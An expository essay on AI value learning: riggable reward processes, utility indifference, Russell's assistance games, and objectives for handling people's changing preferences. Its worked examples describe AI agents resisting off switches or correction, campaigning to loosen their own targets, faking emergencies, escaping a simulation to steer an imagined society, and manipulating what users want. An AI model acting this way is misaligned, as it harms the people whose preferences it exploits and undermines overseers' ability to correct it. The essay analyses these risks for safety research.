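The middle case can still go wrong, even though the child can't exploit a disagreement without knowing about it. A chess example from the same paper shows why. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with a reward for white winning, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 would exclude this, because if the coin comes up heads, which reward function is correct depends on whether the agent reversed the reward.

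Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same expected reward function after every history as some uninfluenceable process. The matching process can require strange goals. In the example of the parents who answer independently, if both say "banker", the child's reward must be one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical one. The agent behaves the same under either process, so the proof doesn't make its behaviour any safer.

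Riggable learning is worse, because the agent may accept a sure loss to get the goal it prefers. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up in. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because becoming a banker then gives 10 − 1 = 9 points, while becoming a doctor gives only 1. Asking the father would have been better by one point by either career's standard. An unriggable agent never accepts such a loss. For every riggable process, there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the agent does.

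### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened otherwise, to remove the agent's influence. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It can't do this if someone wrote the reward an hour ago, or if the reward is the one someone *would* have written had nobody turned the agent on. In the last case, the agent could still slip a note into the envelope, but the note wouldn't be evidence of what the envelope would have contained.

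More generally, designers choose a default behavior for the agent and define the correct goal as the one it would have learned by following that default. The agent can then behave differently, but doing so doesn't change its goal.

The researchers tested this on a small grid with money on one side of the agent and a stethoscope on the other. The father stood one square away, and the mother stood two squares away. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The default was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The ordinary agent accepted the first answer it heard, and if it asked nobody, it gave each career half weight.

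| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each says either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
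| Both say the same, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent goes to the mother to hear something it already knows, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, a trained agent avoids asking, as in *Cake, or death!*. Both parents want a doctor, and the agent stays away from them so it can keep counting the money as half right. It also overestimates how well it has done by 5 points.

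The counterfactual agent does well here partly because the experiment gives it the probabilities. A real agent would have to estimate what people would have told it in a conversation that never happened. Designers would also need to define "asking" and "parent", or the agent might hire someone to play the mother. The researchers concede that the learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Their method therefore requires designers to get much right in advance, although the agent was meant to learn because designers can't foresee everything.

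An uninfluenceable process can also produce a bad goal. If the river agent's designers permanently set its goal as the residents' contentment when the work ends, the process satisfies the definition because nothing the agent does can change that goal, but the agent would still run its campaign.

### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

Another approach lets people change the agent's goal directly and removes its incentive to encourage or resist the change. Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* explains the idea with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Someone else could offer to give the malaria charity £9 a day if the donor switches to Oxfam. The donor would neither gain nor lose by accepting, because by the donor's own standards £10 to Oxfam is worth £1 to the malaria charity.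 The donor therefore has no reason to seek the deal or to refuse it.

Designers can pay an agent in utility instead of money. When people change its goal from $v$ to $w$, its overall score $U$ changes as follows:

$$U = v + K \;\longrightarrow\; U = w - \mathbb{E}(w \mid v \to w) + \mathbb{E}(v \mid v \to v) + K.$$

The constant $K$ holds the adjustments from earlier changes. Of the other two terms, one subtracts the score the agent expects under its new goal, and the other adds the score it would have expected if the old goal had stayed. Suppose the river agent expects 4 points under a strict target and 9 under a lenient one. If the town moves from the strict target to the lenient one, the agent's expected total is 9 − 9 + 4 = 4, the same as before. The agent therefore gains nothing by talking the town into the lenient target, and it doesn't resist a move the other way because it would lose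 nothing. After either change it still has a reason to work hard, because every extra point it earns under the new goal counts in full.

Armstrong's first attempt at the formula subtracted the wrong quantity, the expected score under the old goal after the change. Suppose the new goal $w$ is the old goal $v$ with 10 points taken off every outcome. Switching to $w$ would not affect the agent's behavior, but it would lower the agent's score by 10 points, so the agent would try to prevent the switch. The missing constant caused the same kind of problem in the heroin model. Subtracting the expected value of the new goal instead cancels the constant.

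The idea grew out of work on off switches. An AI that expects people to switch it off has a reason to disable the switch. Some researchers had suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press it, but a false belief in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. Armstrong left the AI's beliefs accurate and changed what it values. The switch's signal passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of permanently blocking it, and the AI's values make it plan as though the signal will be blocked. The agent with a changeable goal likewise plans as though its goal will stay the same. It fully pursues its present goal until the change and the new one afterwards.

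A drawback is that an agent that plans as if its goal will never change gives no weight to the goals it will have later. If it knows that the town will tighten the target next month, and it can save a little today by scrapping the pumps that the stricter target needs, it will scrap them. Armstrong calls this a feature of the design, since true indifference requires it, but accepts that it may be undesirable. The agent may also let the machinery that updates its goals fall apart, or build other agents without it. And it has no incentive to learn, so although it won't block a correction, it won't ask for one. Designers can add a separate motive to seek out its values, which would disturb its indifference, though Armstrong expects that they could estimate by how much.

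A commenter on the post objected that the agent would accept a saboteur's changes as readily as its designers'. Armstrong replied that it is indifferent only to changes that arrive by an approved route, such as certain conversations with certain people, and will resist any others. The designers then have to define the approved route well. An indifferent agent can also lower the town's demands without trying to. If a remark would save it a minute's work and also happen to lower what the town asks for next, the agent will make the remark, because it has no reason to avoid that effect.

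### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell wants an agent that asks people what they want. Machines built on his principles start out uncertain about what people prefer, and researchers study them as players in "assistance games". In the basic game, only the person knows how good each result would be, but both players try to get the best result for the person. The machine starts with a range of guesses and revises them as it watches what the person does.

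Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine proposes the plan and lets the owner switch it off, the owner will allow the plan only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the machine were certain that the plan was good, acting and asking would both be worth 10, so it would gain nothing by deferring. Russell also reports that, in the same framework, the machine tends to leave alone those parts of the world whose value it doesn't know, and that even when it knows nothing about a person's preferences, it will still take actions that give the person more options.

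In the basic game, the machine gains nothing by talking people into wanting less. Suppose the woman with the photographs values a full archive at 10 and a small album at 2. If the machine persuades her to ask for the album, it scores 2. It could gain only if persuasion changed those values, but in this game they are fixed, and the machine can only discover them, much as in uninfluenceable learning. When real preferences change, however, the machine's designers have to specify which ones it should satisfy.

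According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of *Human Compatible*, Russell would have the machine optimise human preferences themselves, instead of some proxy for them, to stop it from engineering preferences that are easy to satisfy. The reader doubts that this is possible, because people always act on proxies. Russell's answer fits his complaint about social media algorithms, where the proxy is clicks. It deals well with a machine that fakes evidence of what people want, for example by pestering them until they press "approve", but not with one that really changes what they want, because the new preferences are then exactly what the machine is supposed to satisfy.

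According to the same reader, Russell also suggests that the machine should consider which whole life a person would choose if they could watch films of their possible futures from beginning to end. This comes closer to an answer, because a woman who saw an assistant gradually talk her out of everything she cared about could reject that future. The suggestion resembles Hibbard's design, in which present people judge future lives, and it has the same weakness, since nobody could take in more than a tiny fraction of the possible films. In his own paper on the proposal, Russell lists among the unsolved problems ensuring that AI systems have no incentive "to change human preferences in order to make them easier to satisfy".

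The proposal also depends on what Russell calls minimal rationality, the assumption behind his easy cases that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Russell argues that if a chess champion resigned every time he could win in one move, it would make no sense to say that he wanted to win. Armstrong had helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, but Russell told the Future of Life Institute that the two of them probably differ mainly in emphasis.

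Some of the machine's good behaviour requires a stronger assumption than minimal rationality. Suppose the plan in the earlier example now has a 90% chance of being good. Acting alone is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Deferring to the owner is worth 9 if the owner always judges correctly. If the owner stops half of the good plans by mistake, deferring is worth only 4.5, and the machine does better by acting alone. So whether the machine accepts correction depends on its estimate of how competent people are at correcting it.

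The assumption also doesn't determine whether the machine should use Bob's earlier or later preferences. Bob makes the choice that is obvious to him both before and after his conversion, so the machine still needs a rule for which preferences count.

### An agent inside its own goal

Designers might try to choose a standard that no agent could influence. One proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, tells an AI to do what an imaginary version of human society would decide after deliberating under ideal conditions. Because these people are imaginary, the AI can't contact them or wear them down with questions. It also can't simulate the whole society, so it has to reason about what they would probably conclude.

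Abram Demski, who distinguished the easy and hard problems of wireheading, describes how an AI could influence even these people. Suppose the ideal society realises that its purpose is to make decisions about the real world, and builds a simulation of that world to understand it better. The simulation contains an exact copy of the AI, which could break out and take control of the society's deliberations.

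The copy runs the same program as the real AI in the same apparent situation, so it makes whatever decision the real AI makes. If the AI decides to break out whenever it finds itself in a simulation, it ends up controlling the imaginary society and can make the society's conclusions whatever it likes. It could make them as easy to satisfy as possible. The AI affects these conclusions only because they depend partly on its choice, since the imaginary people don't exist and no signal passes to them. An observation-utility agent, which judges every plan by the utility function it already has, has the same problem if it must work out what utilities that function assigns and its own decisions are part of the calculation.

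Designers could specify that the ideal society never builds such copies, but then the AI's safety would depend on getting the behaviour of imaginary people right. Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any effect its choices have on its estimate of its own goal, and plan as if it could influence only the real world. This is a form of indifference, and it resembles causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its actions cause and ignore anything else they may be correlated with. Demski suspects the two ideas are closely connected, but thinks his picture is a little too neat and probably wrong somewhere.

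## Whose preferences to fix, and how they may later be changed

An agent whose goal is set by people's preferences on a fixed date gains nothing by changing those preferences afterwards. But it also doesn't adapt when people change their minds for good reasons, as they often do. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice asks her AI assistant to keep her on a healthy diet, then later tells it to order fast food.

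She might just be tired and hungry, the situation her original instruction was meant for. Her doctor might have told her that she no longer needs the diet. Or the assistant might have soothed her worries until she stopped caring. An assistant that holds her to her first request refuses in all three cases, even when her doctor's advice has changed. An assistant that serves her latest preference always orders the food, so it has a reason to soothe her worries.

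### Holding people to their first preferences

The simplest fixed standard scores every step by the preferences the person has at the start:

$$U_{IR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the person's state of mind when the system begins work. This protects Bob if the system meets him before he believes any conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them, the system keeps supplying him with more. If he loses interest, the system converts him again, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob about his preferences again every few months may not solve this, because as long as the system keeps him converted, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

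They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on one man's current preferences. If he starts out approving of his unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

In another case, a person and a robot make onion soup together in the video game *Overcooked*. The player likes carrying finished soups to the counter and doesn't care about putting onions in pots, but doing either job makes her like it more. Her taste is represented by a number θ between 0 and 1, which gives her a bonus of θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each soup. θ starts at 0, and delivering a single onion would raise it to 0.5. A robot that scores the game by her starting taste therefore has a reason to keep her away from the onions, even when adding one would help the team.

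A robot that scores the game by her taste at each moment has the opposite incentive. Every soup takes three onions, so a player who loves onions can earn a bonus of 3 per soup, while one who loves serving can earn only 1. The robot therefore blocks the plates until she learns to like onions.

### Changing people to serve an old goal

A fixed standard can also give the agent a reason to change people, because changing them may be the best way to meet it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit about a reluctant poet. The man's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even though it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would dislike living as a poet. If his original ambition sets the standard, the assistant's best plan is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate every step at −10.

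Another man, Charlie, drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. Whatever amount he aims for, he drinks one unit less. His assistant can get him to drink two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. This raises his score by his original preference from −1 to a perfect 0, but it gives him a new preference that is harder to satisfy. By that new preference, he rates his situation at −5, because he is anxious and still falling short.

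What people want affects what they do, so if the goal concerns someone's own behaviour, the agent can reach it by changing what that person wants. An assistant whose fixed goal is for Alice to eat well might make her afraid of food. The agent labelling family photographs has less reason to change what the owner wants, because the labels don't depend on how the owner feels about them.

### Letting another version of the person decide

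Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time reward and initial preferences. The other six use different versions of the person for scoring, or restrict what the agent may do to the person.

One reason to let a person's final preferences score every step is that people often judge an experience best in hindsight. A student may resent a demanding teacher in October and be grateful in June. But a system that follows this rule will convert Bob even if it can act only once, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100, while the original Bob would score being left alone at 10. Derek's assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he longs to be a poet again when he gives the final scores. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, resembles this objective.

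The natural-shift objective tries to allow for change without rewarding the agent for causing it. It scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the agent had done nothing:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{agent does nothing})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose Alice rates a burger at −10 while she is strict about her diet and at 5 once she has relaxed. Without an assistant, she would have had a 30% chance of relaxing by June, so a burger in June is worth 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 5 = −5.5, and the assistant refuses to order it. By December, the chance would have reached 80%, so a burger then is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = 2, and the assistant orders it.

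Nothing the assistant says to Alice can alter these weights, but they also don't depend on what she actually comes to want. If she still wants to eat well in December, the assistant will count burgers as good for her anyway. The objective also fails Derek, because he would keep his ambition if left alone. His assistant therefore pushes him into poetry, just as it would under his initial preferences.

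The constrained objective rules out any influence on preferences. The agent maximises people's scores at each moment, but only through plans that let their preferences develop exactly as they would have without the agent. Designers then don't have to decide which influences are good. This protects Bob and Derek, but Diana stays on the sofa because the trainer can't give her energy without changing what she wants.

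A myopic agent looks only one step ahead, so it won't campaign slowly to change someone's preferences, but it can still use influence that brings immediate reward, such as clickbait. If Bob has already been converted, it keeps him that way. It also does badly at any task that requires planning.

Designers could instead privilege one version of the person and judge every outcome by that version's preferences. They might choose Bob before his conversion and Diana once she has energy. If they choose well, the results are good. But they need some basis for choosing, and the tired Diana may have a right to be left in peace. For Derek, privileging the ambitious version leads to the life he hates.

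The last candidate permits only behaviour that no version of the person would reject. A plan $\pi$ qualifies if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\text{doing nothing}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score that the version $\theta$ would expect to give the plan. Among the qualifying plans, the agent picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. A reminder about Alice's annual check-up would probably qualify, since she would welcome it whether or not she had given up her diet. This rule is appealing because it guarantees that no version of the person is worse off than if the agent didn't exist. But the tired Diana rejects every nudge, so the trainer again does nothing.

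The rule even allows Charlie's assistant to frighten him. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, and each regards its own anxiety as a harm it would suffer either way, so none of them objects to the change that made him anxious.

The table shows what each objective leads the agent to do when Bob, Derek and the news reader start out in their original states and Diana starts out tired.

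| Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait | Leaves her tired |
| Final preferences | Converts him | Pushes him, then stops at the end | Shows news | Nudges her |
| Natural shift | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait | Leaves her tired |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Leaves her tired |
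| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait | Leaves her tired |
| Privileged, if designers pick a suitable version | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Nudges her |
| No version may reject | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Leaves her tired |

Another possibility is to average across past, present and future versions of a person. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use his argument in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* to argue against assistants that learn only from the past.

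For Bob, the result depends on how much weight his initial and final selves get. Over ten steps, his initial self scores conversion at −1,000 and his converted final self scores it at 1,000. If the system leaves him alone, he stays unconverted, and both selves score that at 100. With equal weights, conversion is worth 0, so the system leaves him alone. It converts him once his final self gets more than 55% of the weight. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so any weights that prevent Bob's conversion also leave her tired.

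### How far the result depends on the examples

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit influence people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple, but one counterexample is enough to show that an objective can go wrong. It doesn't show how often the objective would go wrong in a real product.

Some of the verdicts also rest on moral judgements that readers may dispute, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They consider it undesirable to push Derek into poetry, but someone who values achievement above contentment might say that the assistant gave him what he most wanted. Derek did want it, even though he knew it wouldn't make him happy. Changing that verdict would strengthen the case for the initial, natural-shift and myopic objectives, but all three would still lead the recommender to show clickbait.

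The complaint about excessive caution depends more on the examples. By the researchers' labels, the constrained objective and the rule against rejected behaviour never lead to anything clearly undesirable in the table's four cases. They seem useless partly because the agents helping Bob, Derek and Diana can only influence the person or do nothing. An agent that can label 20,000 photographs has plenty of work that barely affects what anyone wants.

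Even so, both rules could leave a real assistant unable to act. The constrained objective requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the agent, but almost any conversation affects them. The other rule gives a veto to every version of the person that some plan could produce. A more persuasive agent can produce more versions, such as a woman who hates seeing names on photographs, so it could have fewer permitted plans. Kanwal and Tran expect this rule to recommend inaction in many real situations.

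Bob's scores and Diana's are the same, so whatever the particular numbers are, any rule based only on scores is wrong about one of them if he should be left alone and she should get her nudge. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that the model cannot directly represent Bob's objection to being converted or Diana's wish to be someone who exercises. More information could help the agent distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for every situation. They also observe that people usually do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wants are changing, without any theory of whose preferences count.

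### Letting the standard change

If no version of a person is right for every occasion, designers can start with one and provide a way to change it. Hibbard wanted his agent to update its values periodically and thought it might do so at every step. The people already on its list of humans would decide by consensus who else counts as human. He warned that letting the goal evolve could be risky. Existing proofs that agents won't alter their own goals assume that the agent chooses whether to make the change, but in his design the update happens regardless.

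One risk is that the agent can gain by influencing how the river's pollution limit is amended, even though the limit is fixed for a year at a time. Suppose that holding pollution at 10 costs 36 a year, the agent has a two-year contract, and the town reviews the limit after the first year. An honest agent spends 72 in total. An agent that also spends 30 on a campaign during the first year can get the limit raised to 100 and spend nothing in the second, for a total of 66. The list of people has the same weakness, because the agent could gain by persuading current members to admit newcomers who are easy to please.

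Scoring both years by the original limit removes the reward for the campaign. But it gives the agent a reason to obstruct the review if the agent expects the review to change what it does in the second year. In the grid game, one design similarly avoided the user who would correct it. The town needs an agent that neither seeks nor resists amendments.

#### Removing the agent's gain

The town can let the new limit govern the work while still deducting the points the agent would have lost under the old one. If the town relaxes the limit, the agent stops cleaning but still loses 36 points for the second year. It loses 72 points in total if it works honestly in the first year and the limit is then relaxed, and 102 if it campaigns. This is Armstrong's method of compensating an agent for a change of goal, and it relies on a good estimate of the points the agent would have lost under the old limit.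 Alternatively, a different agent could take over after each review, so that the first one never gains from a relaxed limit. That works less well if the successor is a copy and the first agent cares how many points its copy loses.

The town could also forbid the agent to propose amendments, but it might do better to let the agent report facts, on the record, to whoever runs the review, and leave residents to decide whether to propose anything. The agent may be the first to discover that the limit of 10 came from a misprint, and residents would want to know. Because the agent could still choose which facts to report, it is important that the agent gains nothing from the outcome.

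#### Waiting before a change takes effect

A waiting period relies on persuasion fading, as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Suppose the town must confirm any new limit six months after the first vote, and the agent has to spend 10 a month to keep opinion from drifting back. The campaign now costs 30 + 60 = 90. Under the two-year contract, the new limit would apply for only the last six months and save 18, so the campaign would no longer be worthwhile. Under a five-year contract, the limit would apply for three and a half years and save 126, enough to make the campaign worthwhile again.

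The delay also holds up good changes. If Alice's doctor has told her to eat more, she shouldn't have to wait six months for her assistant to agree. Designers could make an exception for emergencies, but then an agent that would benefit from an amendment has a reason to fake an emergency.

#### Independent review

A reviewer who has no dealings with the agent can investigate why people want a change. For the river, the reviewer might have the agent advise a randomly chosen half of the households. If 60% of the advised households want a looser limit and only 20% of the others do, the agent's advice probably accounts for much of the difference. Because neighbours talk, the true effect could be larger than this difference.

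The comparison can't show whether the influence was legitimate, because the advised households may have just learned about the misprint. The reviewer has to read what the agent told the households, correct anything false or one-sided, and ask them again. For Alice, who has no control group, a reviewer could check with her doctor. Reviewers also have their own preferences, and if they rely on an AI to read thousands of conversations, that AI can influence the result too.

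#### Limits on influence

Rather than banning influence, Kanwal and Tran would give each system a budget. They compare the preferences people are expected to have under the agent's policy $\pi$ with those expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between the two. The system must keep $\Delta(t)$ below a cap at every step and keep the sum of $\Delta(t)$ over all steps within the budget. Suppose the residents would keep their limit at 10 without the agent and would accept 14 after talking to it. That difference of 4 uses 4 points of the budget if it lasts one month and 24 if it lasts six. Lasting changes, including those people are glad of, therefore use much more of the budget than passing ones.

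The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the budget. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a baseline of minimal intervention may suit some settings, but that an AI tutor should perhaps be compared with a human tutor, who also changes what students care about. They admit that a baseline without intervention works badly when people are already heading toward addiction or violence.

The formula also has some gaps. Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so it treats a sudden shift the same as a gradual one of equal size. And because the formula compares averages, it could show no influence from an agent that was equally likely to push a resident towards a stricter or a looser limit.

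A limit on size can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but another of Kanwal and Tran's conditions might. They would require that a system not increase, on average, the factual errors behind people's preferences. Spreading conspiracy theories would probably break this rule, while nudging people to exercise wouldn't. The rule offers less protection against an agent that gives people only true reasons to want less. They also propose that people should endorse what happened to them when they look back at the end, but this wouldn't rule out Bob's conversion, because he would endorse it once converted.

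### A week's work and a society's values

Ruth's request for 540 letters by Friday is fairly safe to fix. She is unlikely to change her mind about anything important within the week, and if she does, she can cancel the order and lose at most her $1,000 budget. The agreement also covers only the letters. Carroll and colleagues note that designers can choose a suitable objective by hand for cases as simple as Bob's or Diana's. But a social media system affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics through what it shows them, so its designers need one rule that works for influences they haven't thought of.

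Fixing the values of a whole society would be far riskier, because nobody stands outside the arrangement and can cancel it. Tomašev and colleagues modelled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Social conditions keep changing, and people gradually adapt their values to them. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values, updates that picture at a rate $\lambda$, and pulls the user towards it with strength $\alpha$. If $w$ is the rate at which people learn from their surroundings, then for a single user and assistant under steady change, the user's values trail behind conditions by

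$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}$$

steps' worth of change. With the paper's default settings ($\alpha$ = 0.1, $\lambda$ = 0.1, $w$ = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps. Without any pull from the assistant it would be 20. If the assistant updated its picture five times as fast, the lag would fall to 24. In simulations with 1,000 users, a stronger pull also made people slower to recover from sudden shocks.

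The effect grows when people's values shape their institutions in turn. In the model, if institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from their surroundings, society changes at half the pace that outside events alone would set, or at a third of it with the default assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". They also find that when developers give all assistants the same values, distinct communities become more alike, even if they have little contact.

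These results come from a mathematical model, and some follow almost directly from its assumptions. In the model, the best values are those that fit current conditions, so anything that slows adaptation looks harmful. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claim and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. If a society were becoming crueler, an assistant that reminded people of their earlier values might do some good.

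Their main remedy is to have assistants relearn quickly and reduce their influence on users whose values have fallen behind the times. This has almost no downside in the model, because the assistants don't benefit from users wanting one thing rather than another. But a value-satisfying agent that relearned its goal every day would have an incentive to lower people's wants, because its standard would change with them. Someone would also have to tell the assistant which values suit the times so that it could reduce its influence at the right time.

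On a more pessimistic view, an AI that learns human values can always shape them to some extent, whatever the procedure for amendments. Upbringing, education and culture help form people's values, and AI now contributes to all three. If people could come to be content with any of several ways of life, an AI that serves their values can meet its goal by steering them towards whichever is easiest to provide. Kanwal and Tran likewise think it implausible that AI systems can be kept from influencing preferences, and argue that safeguards should become stricter as a system's influence grows.

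Designers could try to avoid this problem by using the values people held before AI was common, but those people had no opinion about much of what came later. Averaging values over 20 years would make quick manipulation less rewarding, since a 40-point shift that lasted one year would move the average by only 2 points. If the shift lasted all 20 years, the average would move by the full 40. An assistant that answers a child's questions for ten years will also have helped shape the values of the adult who later votes on its standards, even if it never argued for anything.
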